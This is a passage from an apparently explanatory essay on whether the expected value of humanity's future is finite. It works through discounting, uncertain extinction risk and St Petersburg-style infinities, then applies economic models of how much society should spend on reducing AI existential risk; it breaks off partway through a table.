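With cubic growth, the second factor is ((N + 1)/N)³, which approaches 1 as N increases. The same happens with any fixed power, even N¹⁰⁰, so L is 1 minus the risk. With exponential growth, the second factor always equals a, so L is a(1 − q) and the test gives the same threshold as the earlier formula for exponential growth.

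For this reason, Tarsney notes that the total stays finite under cubic growth even if the universe never ends. The total can still be very sensitive to the discount rate. Suppose year t is worth (1 + t/100)³ times as much as the current year. If ρ + λ is 1%, V is 1,600 years at today's value. At 0.1% it is 6.6 million years, and at 0.01% it is 61 billion years.

### The Rethink Priorities result

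Muñoz Morán applied the ratio test to 20 scenarios in the report for Rethink Priorities, which combine four patterns of extinction risk with five patterns of value. The risk is constant, is high during one period, is high during two periods, or falls exponentially towards a floor. Value is constant or grows linearly, quadratically, cubically or along a logistic curve.

A logistic curve begins like exponential growth but levels off at a cap. Its formula is

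value in year t = c/(1 + ((c − s)/s)e^(−kt))

where s is the starting value, c is the cap and k is the early growth rate. If value starts at 1, grows at 2% a year and has a cap of one million, it reaches 403.3 after 300 years, compared with 403.4 without the cap. After 1,000 years it is just below one million, compared with 485 million. Three centuries of steady growth would thus tell us almost nothing about whether a cap exists.

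The total is finite in all 20 scenarios, and so is the value of any cut in risk. In each of the five growth patterns, the ratio of each year's value to the previous year's approaches 1, so L is below 1 if the risk settles at any level above zero. Muñoz Morán notes that the proof would also hold if value grew at a constant percentage below the threshold for divergence.

Muñoz Morán's main proposition is that V is finite if extinction risk does not converge to zero. This wording is slightly too broad, because the proof also requires the risk to converge to some level. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with no risk in between. The risk never converges, and humanity is certain to die out eventually. But each safe stretch is twice as long as the one before and half as likely to be reached, so each adds half a year of expected value. The sum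 is infinite even though value per year never grows. The result therefore doesn't cover dangers separated by ever longer periods of safety.

Muñoz Morán states two exceptions: uncapped exponential growth, which the limits on matter and speed make implausible, and a risk that falls exponentially to zero.

### When the risk fades away

A risk that fades to zero can make V infinite without any growth, as the earlier example of a risk that halves every century showed. If the risk is 0.2% this year and falls by 1% of its current level every year, humanity has an 82% chance of never dying out, so every future year of constant value adds at least 0.82 years to the total. If the risk instead fell towards a floor of 0.01% a year, the total would be about 8,200 years.

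The risk must also fall quickly enough. If it is 2/(t + 1,000) in year t, it starts at 0.2% and approaches zero, but humanity still dies out eventually, after an average of only 999 years.

Time preference removes this exception, since at ρ = 1% even an endless, perfectly safe series of equally good years is worth no more than 100 such years undiscounted.

Even without time preference, preventing extinction need not have infinite value. Tarsney's model also allows for events that would undo the effect of a catastrophe, such as another intelligent species evolving or an alien civilisation arriving. Suppose such a successor has a constant chance, however small, of appearing each year, and that its future would be as good as ours. The expected difference in value between survival and extinction would then shrink exponentially with time. If value per year stayed constant, saving humanity would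 be worth a finite amount even if V were infinite. The argument fails if the successor would probably be much worse, or would never appear.

### How large a finite future could be

A fixed end date makes V finite whatever happens to risk, because the total cannot exceed the number of years multiplied by the value of the best year. Tarsney takes the end to be about 10¹⁴ years away, when the last stars burn out. But an end date alone is a weak constraint. If value grew at 2% a year until then, the total would have about 860 billion digits.

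A finite stock of energy gives a tighter limit, provided that each unit of value uses up at least some minimum amount. Ord discusses one such minimum for computers, the energy needed to erase a bit of information. This energy is proportional to the temperature, so a civilisation could compute far more by waiting for the universe to cool. The cooling stops at about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, which Ord expects the universe to reach in 1.4 trillion years. At that temperature, all the reachable energy except dark energy would be enough to erase about 10¹²² bits. Ord doubts that any hardware could work in such cold, so the practical limit is probably much lower.

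These limits still allow an astronomically large future. In one of Tarsney's scenarios, the average star supports 300 million people. If people settled 10²¹ stars, the bottom of Ord's range, a billion years of that civilisation would be worth about 4 × 10²⁸ years like the present one. In another scenario, computers use each star's energy to run simulated minds, and each star supports about 30 quadrillion times as many lives as in the first.

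The extinction hazard determines whether such a future adds much to V. If the hazard is 0.01% a year, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is about one in 10^43,000, so the settled galaxies would add practically nothing. With a hazard of one in ten billion a year, that chance is 90%.

Muñoz Morán's default floor, chosen "for no particular reason", is 0.01% a year. At that rate, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving each century but almost no chance of surviving another million years. If the same risk had applied in the past, humanity's chance of lasting the 300,000 years it already has would have been one in eleven trillion. New technology could make the future more dangerous than the past, but nobody has shown that the danger would stay at that level for a million years.

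This objection weakens the report's estimates of size, but not its mathematics. The proof works with any positive floor on the annual risk of extinction. If the floor were one in a trillion, a future of constant annual value could be worth a trillion times as much as a single year, and no evidence available today could distinguish that floor from zero. Ord also gives a reason to expect a low floor, which is that a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to settlements in others once the expansion of space had separated them. The limits on energy and time are therefore a better reason than a permanent risk of extinction to think V is finite.

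If the reachable universe has a fixed value, reaching it safely matters much more than reaching it soon. Ord calculates that each year of delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable volume. A year's pause would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of success by more than that proportion. With pure time preference of 1% a year, however, the same delay loses about 50 million times as much value.

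Ord's limits depend on the current standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model. Dark energy might also offer a way around the limits, because its total amount grows without bound as space expands, though nobody knows how to use it. Tarsney sets aside theories in which the universe passes through endless cycles and a civilisation might survive from one to the next, so that value would not end when the stars die.

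## Uncertainty about the gap between discounting and growth

The gap s = ρ + λ − γ is uncertain because nobody knows how dangerous the next ten thousand years will be or how fast value will grow in that time, and philosophers disagree about pure time preference. Calculating V = v/s from a best estimate of the gap underestimates the expected value of the future, perhaps by an infinite amount. The argument for unbounded value is strongest under this uncertainty, because a defender only has to show that the gap might be narrow.

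### Averaging over possible gaps

Suppose the gap, s, is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. At the average gap of 1%, V is 100 years. But V is 200 years if the gap is 0.5% and 67 years if it is 1.5%, so its expected value is 133 years. Narrowing the gap from 1% by half a percentage point adds 100 years, whereas widening it by the same amount removes only 33. Because of this asymmetry, the average of 1/s is higher than 1 divided by the average of s whenever s is uncertain.

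If the gap could be anything from a to b, with every value equally likely, the average of 1/s is

ln(b/a)/(b − a)

For gaps between 0.1% and 2%, this gives 158 years, compared with 95 years at the average gap of 1.05%. Half of the 158 years comes from gaps below 0.45%, which have only an 18% chance of occurring. The table shows what happens as the lower end approaches zero and the upper end stays at 2%.

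| Narrowest possible gap | V at the average gap | Expected value of V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 158 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 266 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 380 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 495 |
| 0 | 100 | infinite |

The expected value rises without limit as the narrowest gap shrinks toward zero, but very slowly. Making that gap ten times narrower adds only about 110 years to it. For the expected value to reach a million years, the narrowest gap would need more than 8,600 zeros after the decimal point.

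Whether the expected value is infinite depends on how likely the smallest gaps are. Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, puts pure time preference, ρ, between zero and roughly 1% a year, and adds that nobody really knows. Suppose growth and extinction risk cancel out, so that the gap equals ρ. If every value of ρ from 0 to 1% is equally likely, the expected value of V is infinite. If the probability density is instead proportional to ρ over that range, as Weitzman assumes near zero, the expected value is 200 years, and no observation could tell us which assumption is right.

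The expected value is also infinite if there is any positive probability, even one in a million, that growth matches discounting forever. The physical limits on growth count against this possibility, but ρ + λ could still be very small.

### Why the lowest rate dominates

The same effect changes how economists discount distant money. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues that someone unsure of the discount rate should average the present values that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves. The next table does this for £1 when the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%.

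| Years until payment | Value at 1% | Value at 5% | Average value | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5p | 61.4p | 76.0p | 2.8% |
| 100 | 37.0p | 0.8p | 18.9p | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.7p | almost nothing | 0.35p | 1.1% |

For a payment a century away, 98% of the average present value comes from the 1% case, because discounting at 5% reduces the value in the other case almost to zero. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would undervalue a payment 500 years away by a factor of about 9,000.

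Britain and France use discount rates that decline with time, an idea that Freeman, Groom and Pizer trace to Weitzman. The argument for declining rates requires uncertainty about future interest rates to persist. If interest rates always returned to a known average, a period of low rates would make little difference to the value of a payment 500 years away. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to compare a model in which rates wander indefinitely with one in which they return to an average, but the data did not establish which model was correct.

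Weitzman also assumes that the investment is small and that its payoff is unrelated to how the rest of the world fares. Preventing extinction doesn't fit the second assumption well, because survival is worth most in futures that go well.

The smallest possible gap therefore has the most influence on the expected value of the distant future. If that gap is 0.1%, the expected present value of each successive year eventually shrinks by about 0.1%, so V has a finite expected value. The expected value of V can be infinite only if the possible gaps come arbitrarily close to zero.

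### An unknown extinction risk

Extinction risk alone can provide such gaps, without any growth. Suppose every century has the same value and the same extinction risk q, but nobody knows what q is, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all these values:

∫₀¹ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1)

Humanity has a one in two chance of surviving one century, one in three of surviving two, and one in 101 of surviving a hundred. If q were definitely 50%, the average of the possible values, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be about one in 10³⁰.

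The expected number of centuries is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which diverges, so the expected value of V is infinite. This is true even though humanity is practically certain to die out eventually and has only an even chance of surviving the first century. If the risk were known to be 50% per century, V would be one century.

The chance of surviving falls so slowly because survival is evidence that the risk is low. Someone who starts with this uncertainty and sees humanity survive 99 centuries should put the risk in the next century at one in 101.

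The expected total also grows slowly towards infinity. The first million centuries contribute 13.4 centuries of expected value, and the first trillion contribute 27. A trillion centuries is 10¹⁴ years, about when Tarsney expects the last stars to burn out. If value ends then, the expected total is 27 centuries instead of infinite.

The assumption that all values of q are equally likely is arbitrary, and the result depends on how likely q is to be near zero. If the likelihood of each value were proportional to q, the expected total would be exactly one century.

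### Does a cut in risk inherit the infinity?

Reducing risk can have finite value even when the expected value of the future is infinite. The calculations here are original and extend Thorstad's century model to cases where q is unknown.

In that model, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv at every q, so the average over q is also fv. For example, removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century, even though the expected value of V is infinite.

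A programme might instead remove a fixed number of percentage points. It can't remove more risk than exists, so if it can remove at most d, it removes the whole risk whenever q is below d, which is worth v. If q is above d, the programme is worth dv/q. The average is

dv + dv ∫ from d to 1 of (1/q) dq = dv(1 + ln(1/d))

If the programme removes up to one percentage point of risk, d is 0.01 and the programme is worth 0.056v, or 5.6 years of value. At a known risk of 50% it would be worth two years, so uncertainty nearly triples its value but doesn't make it infinite. It would be a mistake to multiply one percentage point by the expected value of V, which is infinite, because in the cases where V is largest there is less than one point of risk to remove.

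The expected value is infinite again if the cut in risk lasts forever, because a permanent cut by a fraction f is worth fv/((1 − f)q) and the average of 1/q is infinite. It is also infinite for a cut lasting one century if the Nth century is N times as valuable as the present one, because that cut is worth fv/q.

The infinite expected value also returns if the present danger is unrelated to later ones, as it might be in a time of perils. Suppose the AI transition carries a separate risk of 10%, and knowing this wouldn't change our estimate of q in the centuries that follow. Cutting that risk by one percentage point then adds one point to the chance of reaching a future of infinite expected value, however small q turns out to be. In practice the risks are probably somewhat related, because a civilisation that handles AI well is more likely to handle later threats well.

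The table compares these cases, in centuries of present value. The last column assumes that all value ends after a trillion centuries.

| Cut in risk | Expected value with no end date | Expected value with an end date |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of this century's risk | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Up to one percentage point this century | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| A tenth of the risk in every century | infinite | 3.0 |
| A tenth of this century's risk, with linear growth | infinite | 2.7 |
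| A tenth of this century's risk, with quadratic growth | infinite | 100 billion |
| One percentage point of a separate AI risk | infinite | 0.27 |

Most of the infinite entries become small if there is an end date, even a very distant one. Quadratic growth is the exception, because the value of later centuries rises faster than their probability falls.

Uncertainty can greatly increase the expected value of reducing AI risk without making it infinite. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the risk after the AI transition will be 0.01% per century, and otherwise it will be 20%. The average risk is 18%, at which V would be 4.6 centuries. But the expected value of V is about 1,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the low-risk case. Reducing a separate AI risk by one percentage point is then worth about ten centuries. A sceptic about lasting safety would have to give the low-risk case less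 than one chance in a thousand for that value to fall below about a seventh of a century.

### Growth stocks and the St Petersburg game

Infinite expected values were a problem long before anyone applied them to human extinction. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The one-half chance of $2 adds $1 to the expected payoff, as do the one-quarter chance of $4 and every later outcome, so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet the player wins $4 or less three times out of four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, many commentators agree with the philosopher Ian Hacking that few people would pay even $25 to play.

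David Durand pointed out in 1957 that the Gordon formula describes a game of this kind. In Durand's version, as Eisdorfer and Giaccotto present it, the coin lands heads with probability r/(1 + r), which is about 4.8% at a discount rate of 5%. The player receives D if the first toss is tails, D(1 + g) if the second is also tails, and so on until heads ends the game. The chance of receiving the payment for toss t is 1/(1 + r)^t, which is also the factor by which an investor would discount it. The expected payoff therefore equals the Gordon value of the share, and is infinite if g is at least r.

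The coin is only an analogy for a company's prospects, but it describes humanity's almost literally, since heads corresponds to extinction. Durand was pessimistic about valuing fast-growing companies, and Graham (1957) quotes his conclusion that the problem offers "no great hope of a satisfactory solution".

Eisdorfer and Giaccotto think the problem can be solved if growth fades. In their model, a company's growth may start very high but drifts back towards a long-run average, and only that average affects whether the share has a finite value. Risk also helps keep the value finite, as Gordon argued, because it raises the discount rate. With a riskless interest rate of 3.7% and growth that returns to its average quickly, the highest long-run growth rate that keeps the share's value finite ranges from 7.2% to 15.3%, depending on how closely the dividends follow the stock market.

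Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, argues that no rational person would believe the casino could pay the promised prizes. On his view, the absurd result comes from assuming that the gambler does believe this, not from any fault in expected value. A casino with $33.6 million could cover 25 tosses, so the game would be worth about $25. With $1.1 trillion it could cover 40 tosses, and the game would be worth about $40.

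Critics reply that a game with a limited bank is a different game, so its finite value does not show what the original is worth. This matters more to a decision theorist than to someone who wants to know what the actual future is worth. Shapley's objection is strong against endless exponential growth, which the reachable universe could not sustain, but weaker against a low extinction risk, because a stable population could live for billions of years on a small part of the available energy. So we may have good reason to reject an infinite payoff and still believe in an astronomical one.

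### The dismal theorem

Weitzman later found that uncertainty about economic collapse, like uncertainty about growth, can produce an infinity. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. They should give up more if people then might be very poor. At η = 2, an extra pound does 100 times as much good if consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.

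Each further tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra pound 100 times as useful. The average usefulness is finite only if each further tenfold fall eventually becomes less than a hundredth as likely as the one before. This holds if the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width.

In reality they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails: extreme outcomes are much more likely than under the bell curve. Far enough into the tail, a further tenfold fall is almost as likely as the last one, but it still makes an extra pound 100 times as useful. The average usefulness of an extra pound is therefore infinite, and no finite amount of data changes this.

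In Weitzman's model, the price people should pay is finite because the model includes a floor, the level of consumption below which people die. Weitzman infers the floor from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If η is 2 and a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If a life is worth 1,000 years, the floor is about 0.1%. The price rises without bound as the value placed on survival increases, a result Weitzman named the dismal theorem. Like premise 4 of the argument from the Gordon formula, the theorem describes what happens as a number approaches a limit.

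The theorem gives little support to the idea that extinction is infinitely bad. The infinity comes from people who are still alive but have almost nothing to consume, and Weitzman uses death to remove the infinity. Another economics paper, *Policymaking for Posterity* (2008), concludes that even human extinction does not merit infinite negative utility.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, criticised the theorem on several grounds. Weitzman (2009) describes and answers these criticisms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. One criticism was that the welfare function can produce extreme results at very low consumption. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same kind of function, so Nordhaus's results also depended on a guess about extremes.

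Nordhaus also questioned the evidence for fat tails. Weitzman had combined 22 studies of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, treating each as a separate, equally credible model. Their typical estimate was a 5% chance of warming above 6.4°C. Nordhaus treated the studies as repeated measurements of the same quantity, which lowers the estimated chance of extreme warming. Weitzman accepted that the chance might be nearer 2%, but still found it disturbing.

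The objection most relevant to AI is that people can learn and change course before a disaster is complete. Weitzman doubted that they could do so in time with climate change, because about a fifth of any added carbon dioxide remains in the air after 1,000 years. For AI, the strength of this objection depends on whether failures would give a clear warning while humans could still correct them.

Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, removes the infinity by limiting how useful an extra pound can be. Willingness to pay is then finite even with fat tails, and can be lower than with thin ones. Weitzman objects to this kind of fix because the result then depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. In *Additive Damages*, Weitzman recommends reading such infinities as an "uncomfortably big number". The objection is fair for very poor futures, where the choice of limit can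 change the answer enormously. It applies less to the case of unknown extinction risk and constant value, where moving the end date from a million centuries to a trillion only doubles the total.

### Choosing between infinite values

If V has an infinite expected value that is independent of the present danger, expected value cannot rank projects. A programme that reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point has an infinite expected gain, and so does one that reduces it by a millionth of a point. As in the diverging century models, subtracting one infinity from the other does not show which programme is better. Nor does expected value count against a reckless experiment that raises the risk from 10% to 11%, because an 89% chance of an infinitely valuable future has the same infinite expected value as a 90% chance. Someone who wants to prefer the better programme or reject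 the experiment needs another rule.

One option is to cap the total value of an entire future. Capping each person's yearly welfare is not enough, because the number of people and years could still grow. In the St Petersburg game, if each dollar counts as one unit of value, up to a cap of 100 units per prize, the game is worth only about $7.56. Bernoulli's older proposal, that the value of money rises with its logarithm, fails if each prize is the square of the one before ($100, $10,000, $100 million and so on), because the expected value is then infinite again.

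If the value of a civilisation has an upper limit, every cut in risk has a finite value, because a cut of one percentage point can be worth at most a hundredth of that limit. However, someone has to choose the limit, and the answer then depends mainly on that choice. A limit also means that once a civilisation is good enough, adding a billion happy lives makes almost no difference to its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether there is any such point, since a person with everything they want might still wish the same for more people.

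Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. In the unknown-risk example, ignoring chances below one in a million excludes everything after about a million centuries, leaving an expected total of 13.4 centuries. A threshold of one in a trillion gives 27 centuries, so the choice of threshold matters little. But if value grows linearly, the totals are about a million centuries and a trillion centuries, respectively.

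Ignoring small probabilities can also rule out useful work. If each of 100,000 projects reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in ten million, ignoring probabilities below one in a million would rule out every project, although together they would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Weitzman argues that a small probability does not justify ignoring a disaster unless the probability multiplied by the harm is also small.

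We could instead generalize the century-by-century comparison used for those models, and prefer one project to another if, from some date onward, its expected total so far is always higher. This rule ranks a two-point cut above a one-point cut and rejects the reckless experiment, without requiring a limit on value or a probability threshold.

Some comparisons never settle, however. Suppose one project yields 2 units in every odd year, and another yields 1 unit in the first year and 2 in every even year. Their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4 and 1, 3, 3, 5, so the lead changes every year forever. The rule can rank cuts in risk against each other, but when the advantage of a cut grows without limit, it still prefers that cut to any finite benefit today, however small the cut is.

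The remaining response is to treat an infinite result as a sign that the model has failed. Valuers do this when a company's growth rate exceeds its discount rate, and there are good physical reasons to do the same for a model with endless growth or no end date. But expected value gives weight to every theory with a positive probability. If there is a one in a billion chance that Ord's cosmology is wrong and value can continue forever without shrinking, the expected total is infinite again. Getting a finite answer requires either giving all such theories a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could justify, or choosing to exclude them from the calculation.

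## From the value of the future to spending on AI safety

How much a cut in risk is worth and how much society should pay for it are separate questions. A one-off cut of Δp in the risk is worth Δp × V, where V is the value of the future, so its worth has no upper limit if V has none. But the payment has to come out of income, which is limited, and it makes sense only if the money actually lowers the risk.

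### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies mostly infer it from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

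These figures describe small risks, and hardly anyone could pay $10 million to escape certain death. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death from AI is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the roughly $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. Avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million, or nearly twelve years of output per person.

### How much would a selfish society spend?

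Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what society should pay if only people alive today count. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is larger.

In the model, society spends a share x of its income on safety every year for ten years. At the end of that time it faces a single risk of extinction, p(x), which is lower the more it has spent. Spending should rise until the last dollar costs as much welfare as it gains:

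welfare from one more dollar of consumption = fall in p from one more dollar of spending × discounted value of surviving

Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend an amount equal to 1.8% of its consumption on safety.

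The full model replaces these rough numbers with a curve relating spending to risk. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Half of it can't be removed at any price, and spending one year's GDP removes half of the rest, lowering the total to 0.75%. Jones sets η at 2, so extra consumption quickly becomes less useful, and discounts the future by 1% a year. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

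Halving the initial risk cuts the recommended share to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9%. More effective spending can also lower the recommended share. When spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the share falls to 12.5%, because society gets most of the available safety for less money.

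Jones also adds modest concern for future people, equivalent to one further generation the size of today's population. This more than triples the value of surviving and raises spending to 29.5% of GDP.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones still recommends spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

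### Counting ten years of costs

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 10% of income for ten years costs one year's income, about $85,000 per person, and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The programme therefore costs more than three times its benefit, yet Jones's equation implies that spending should be even higher.

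The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. The equation expresses the value of life in years of consumption, but people give up consumption throughout a ten-year period, so it compares the programme's whole benefit with about a tenth of its cost. If all ten years of cost are counted and the other baseline numbers stay the same, the best policy is to spend nothing.

But Jones's broader conclusion doesn't depend on the baseline. With all ten years of cost included, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer to some questions in a large survey of AI researchers, the best share is about 8% of GDP. At a 1% risk, the best share is about 5% if Jones's one future generation is included. So large budgets are still easy to justify, but only with a higher risk, some concern for future people, or cheaper ways of reducing the risk than the baseline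 assumes.

### What happens to spending as V explodes

The same equation shows what happens if the future is worth far more than the lives of people alive today. Let m be the number of times by which the value of surviving exceeds Jones's baseline. With the other baseline numbers filled in, the condition for the best share x becomes

2^(10x) = 4.23 × m × (1 − x)²

The left side comes from the falling returns to safety spending, and (1 − x)² comes from the greater loss from each further cut in consumption as less of it remains. Counting all ten years of cost replaces 4.23 with 0.423. The solutions in the table are new calculations, except for the 15.8% in the top row, which is from the paper.

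| Value of surviving, compared with the baseline | Share of income spent, Jones's equation | Risk that remains | Share of income spent, counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0 |
| 10 times | 40% | 0.53% | 16% |
| 100 times | 60% | 0.51% | 40% |
| 1,000 times | 77% | 0.50% | 60% |
| 1 million times | 99% | 0.50% | 96% |

Each tenfold increase in V makes a given cut in risk ten times as valuable, but it raises spending by a smaller and smaller amount. With V at 1,000 times the baseline, removing all the removable risk would be worth about 600 years of consumption. In Jones's equation, society would then spend 77% of its income for ten years, a total of less than eight years' income.

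The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. As x nears 1, the right side of the equation shrinks to zero, however large m is, while the left side stays above 1, so the two sides must be equal at some x below 1. In practice the share would have to be much lower, since safety researchers and the people who produce their food also need to consume.

Most of the extra money achieves very little, since raising the share from 40% to 99% removes only 0.03 percentage points of risk. Half a percentage point of risk remains however much is spent. An infinite V would make that remaining risk infinitely bad but would not give anyone a way to reduce it.

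### Would society pay, and would the money work?

Spending on another extinction risk is far below what the value of a statistical life implies. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a comment on Jones's paper, examines American efforts to deflect asteroids. At a generous estimate, the programme cost $3 billion and lowered the chance of a strike that would wipe out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That is about 4,000 American lives saved on average, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the value per life that Jones would use.

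Americans seem to care about the threat from asteroids. In a 2023 survey, 60% said asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough to guard against a very unlikely disaster. Countries may also rely on one another to pay. The temptation is stronger with AI, because a country that leaves caution to others can profit by developing the technology faster.

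Chevalier also questions whether the loss from extinction equals the sum of the individual deaths. The economist Danial Lashkari raises the same doubt in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* and adds that safety spending may be hard to separate from AI development. Many proposals for reducing the risk also change how or how fast companies build AI, so their cost includes delayed or lost benefits. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not ask what incentives it would have.

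More money could even increase the risk of catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build AI with general human-level abilities. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings that AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom on arrival depends on the size of the market. In a large enough market, companies keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. A government that simply gave AI companies more money might therefore make Δp negative, and a larger V would make that mistake worse.

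### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should leave the enormous value of the future out of their calculations. If the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that acted on this view might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of risky research, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To afford this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Voters would not keep such a government in power, so a democracy could not sustain the policy.

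Ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do now. Shulman and Thornley, for example, propose a ten-year US package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at once and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive.

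The benefit is more than twenty times the cost under assumptions they find more reasonable: a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

The figure of 0.1 points is based on judgement, and the package would still pay for itself at 0.062 points. Most of the money goes to biosecurity. AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion, which would be worth spending, on the cautious assumptions, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 65,000.

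If Jones's economy is the United States, Shulman and Thornley assume that their package reduces risk more than twenty times as much per dollar as the spending in his baseline. This difference explains why they can justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars by counting only the lives of people alive today, while Jones's baseline justifies no spending once the full cost is counted. Neither estimate is based on evidence of how much past safety spending reduced the risk.

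### The longtermist reply

A longtermist can reply that this approach leaves out most of what is at stake. Suppose the government has already funded everything that passes the ordinary test, and a further programme would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions, the American lives it would save are worth $65 billion, so the government should reject it. But if survival is worth 1,000 times as much once future generations count, the benefit is $65 trillion, and rejecting the programme would be a terrible mistake. The longtermist can say that voters' unwillingness to pay for it shows only that they care too little about the future.

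Shulman and Thornley do not deny that the stakes could be that large. They argue that the extra spending would achieve little, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and each measure reduces the amount of risk the next can remove. In their illustration, an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of starting and a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

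This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how steep they are. A quarter of a percentage point matters a great deal to someone who thinks V is astronomical. In Jones's model with the full cost counted, a selfish society removes none of the risk, whereas one that values survival 1,000 times as much removes nearly all of the half that can be removed. Shulman and Thornley's claim that the two policies would lower existential risk by similar amounts therefore holds only if some effective measures are cheap and few good ones cost more.

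Their political argument is harder to answer, because a policy can't protect anyone if no democracy will maintain it. They also leave longtermists a way to influence the budget, since cost–benefit analysis can include what people are willing to pay for moral reasons, as American regulators have done in valuing wheelchair access. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe.

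Persuasion might raise that amount. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked respondents to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

### Growth against survival in *The Economics of p(doom)*

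The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* does count the long-run future, discounting it at between 0.2% and 5% a year. Growiec and Prettner compare a world without an AI takeover, in which consumption grows at 1.75% a year, with one in which AI runs the economy and growth reaches as much as 40%. They ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth. The table gives their answers for 30% growth.

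| η | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no answer | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
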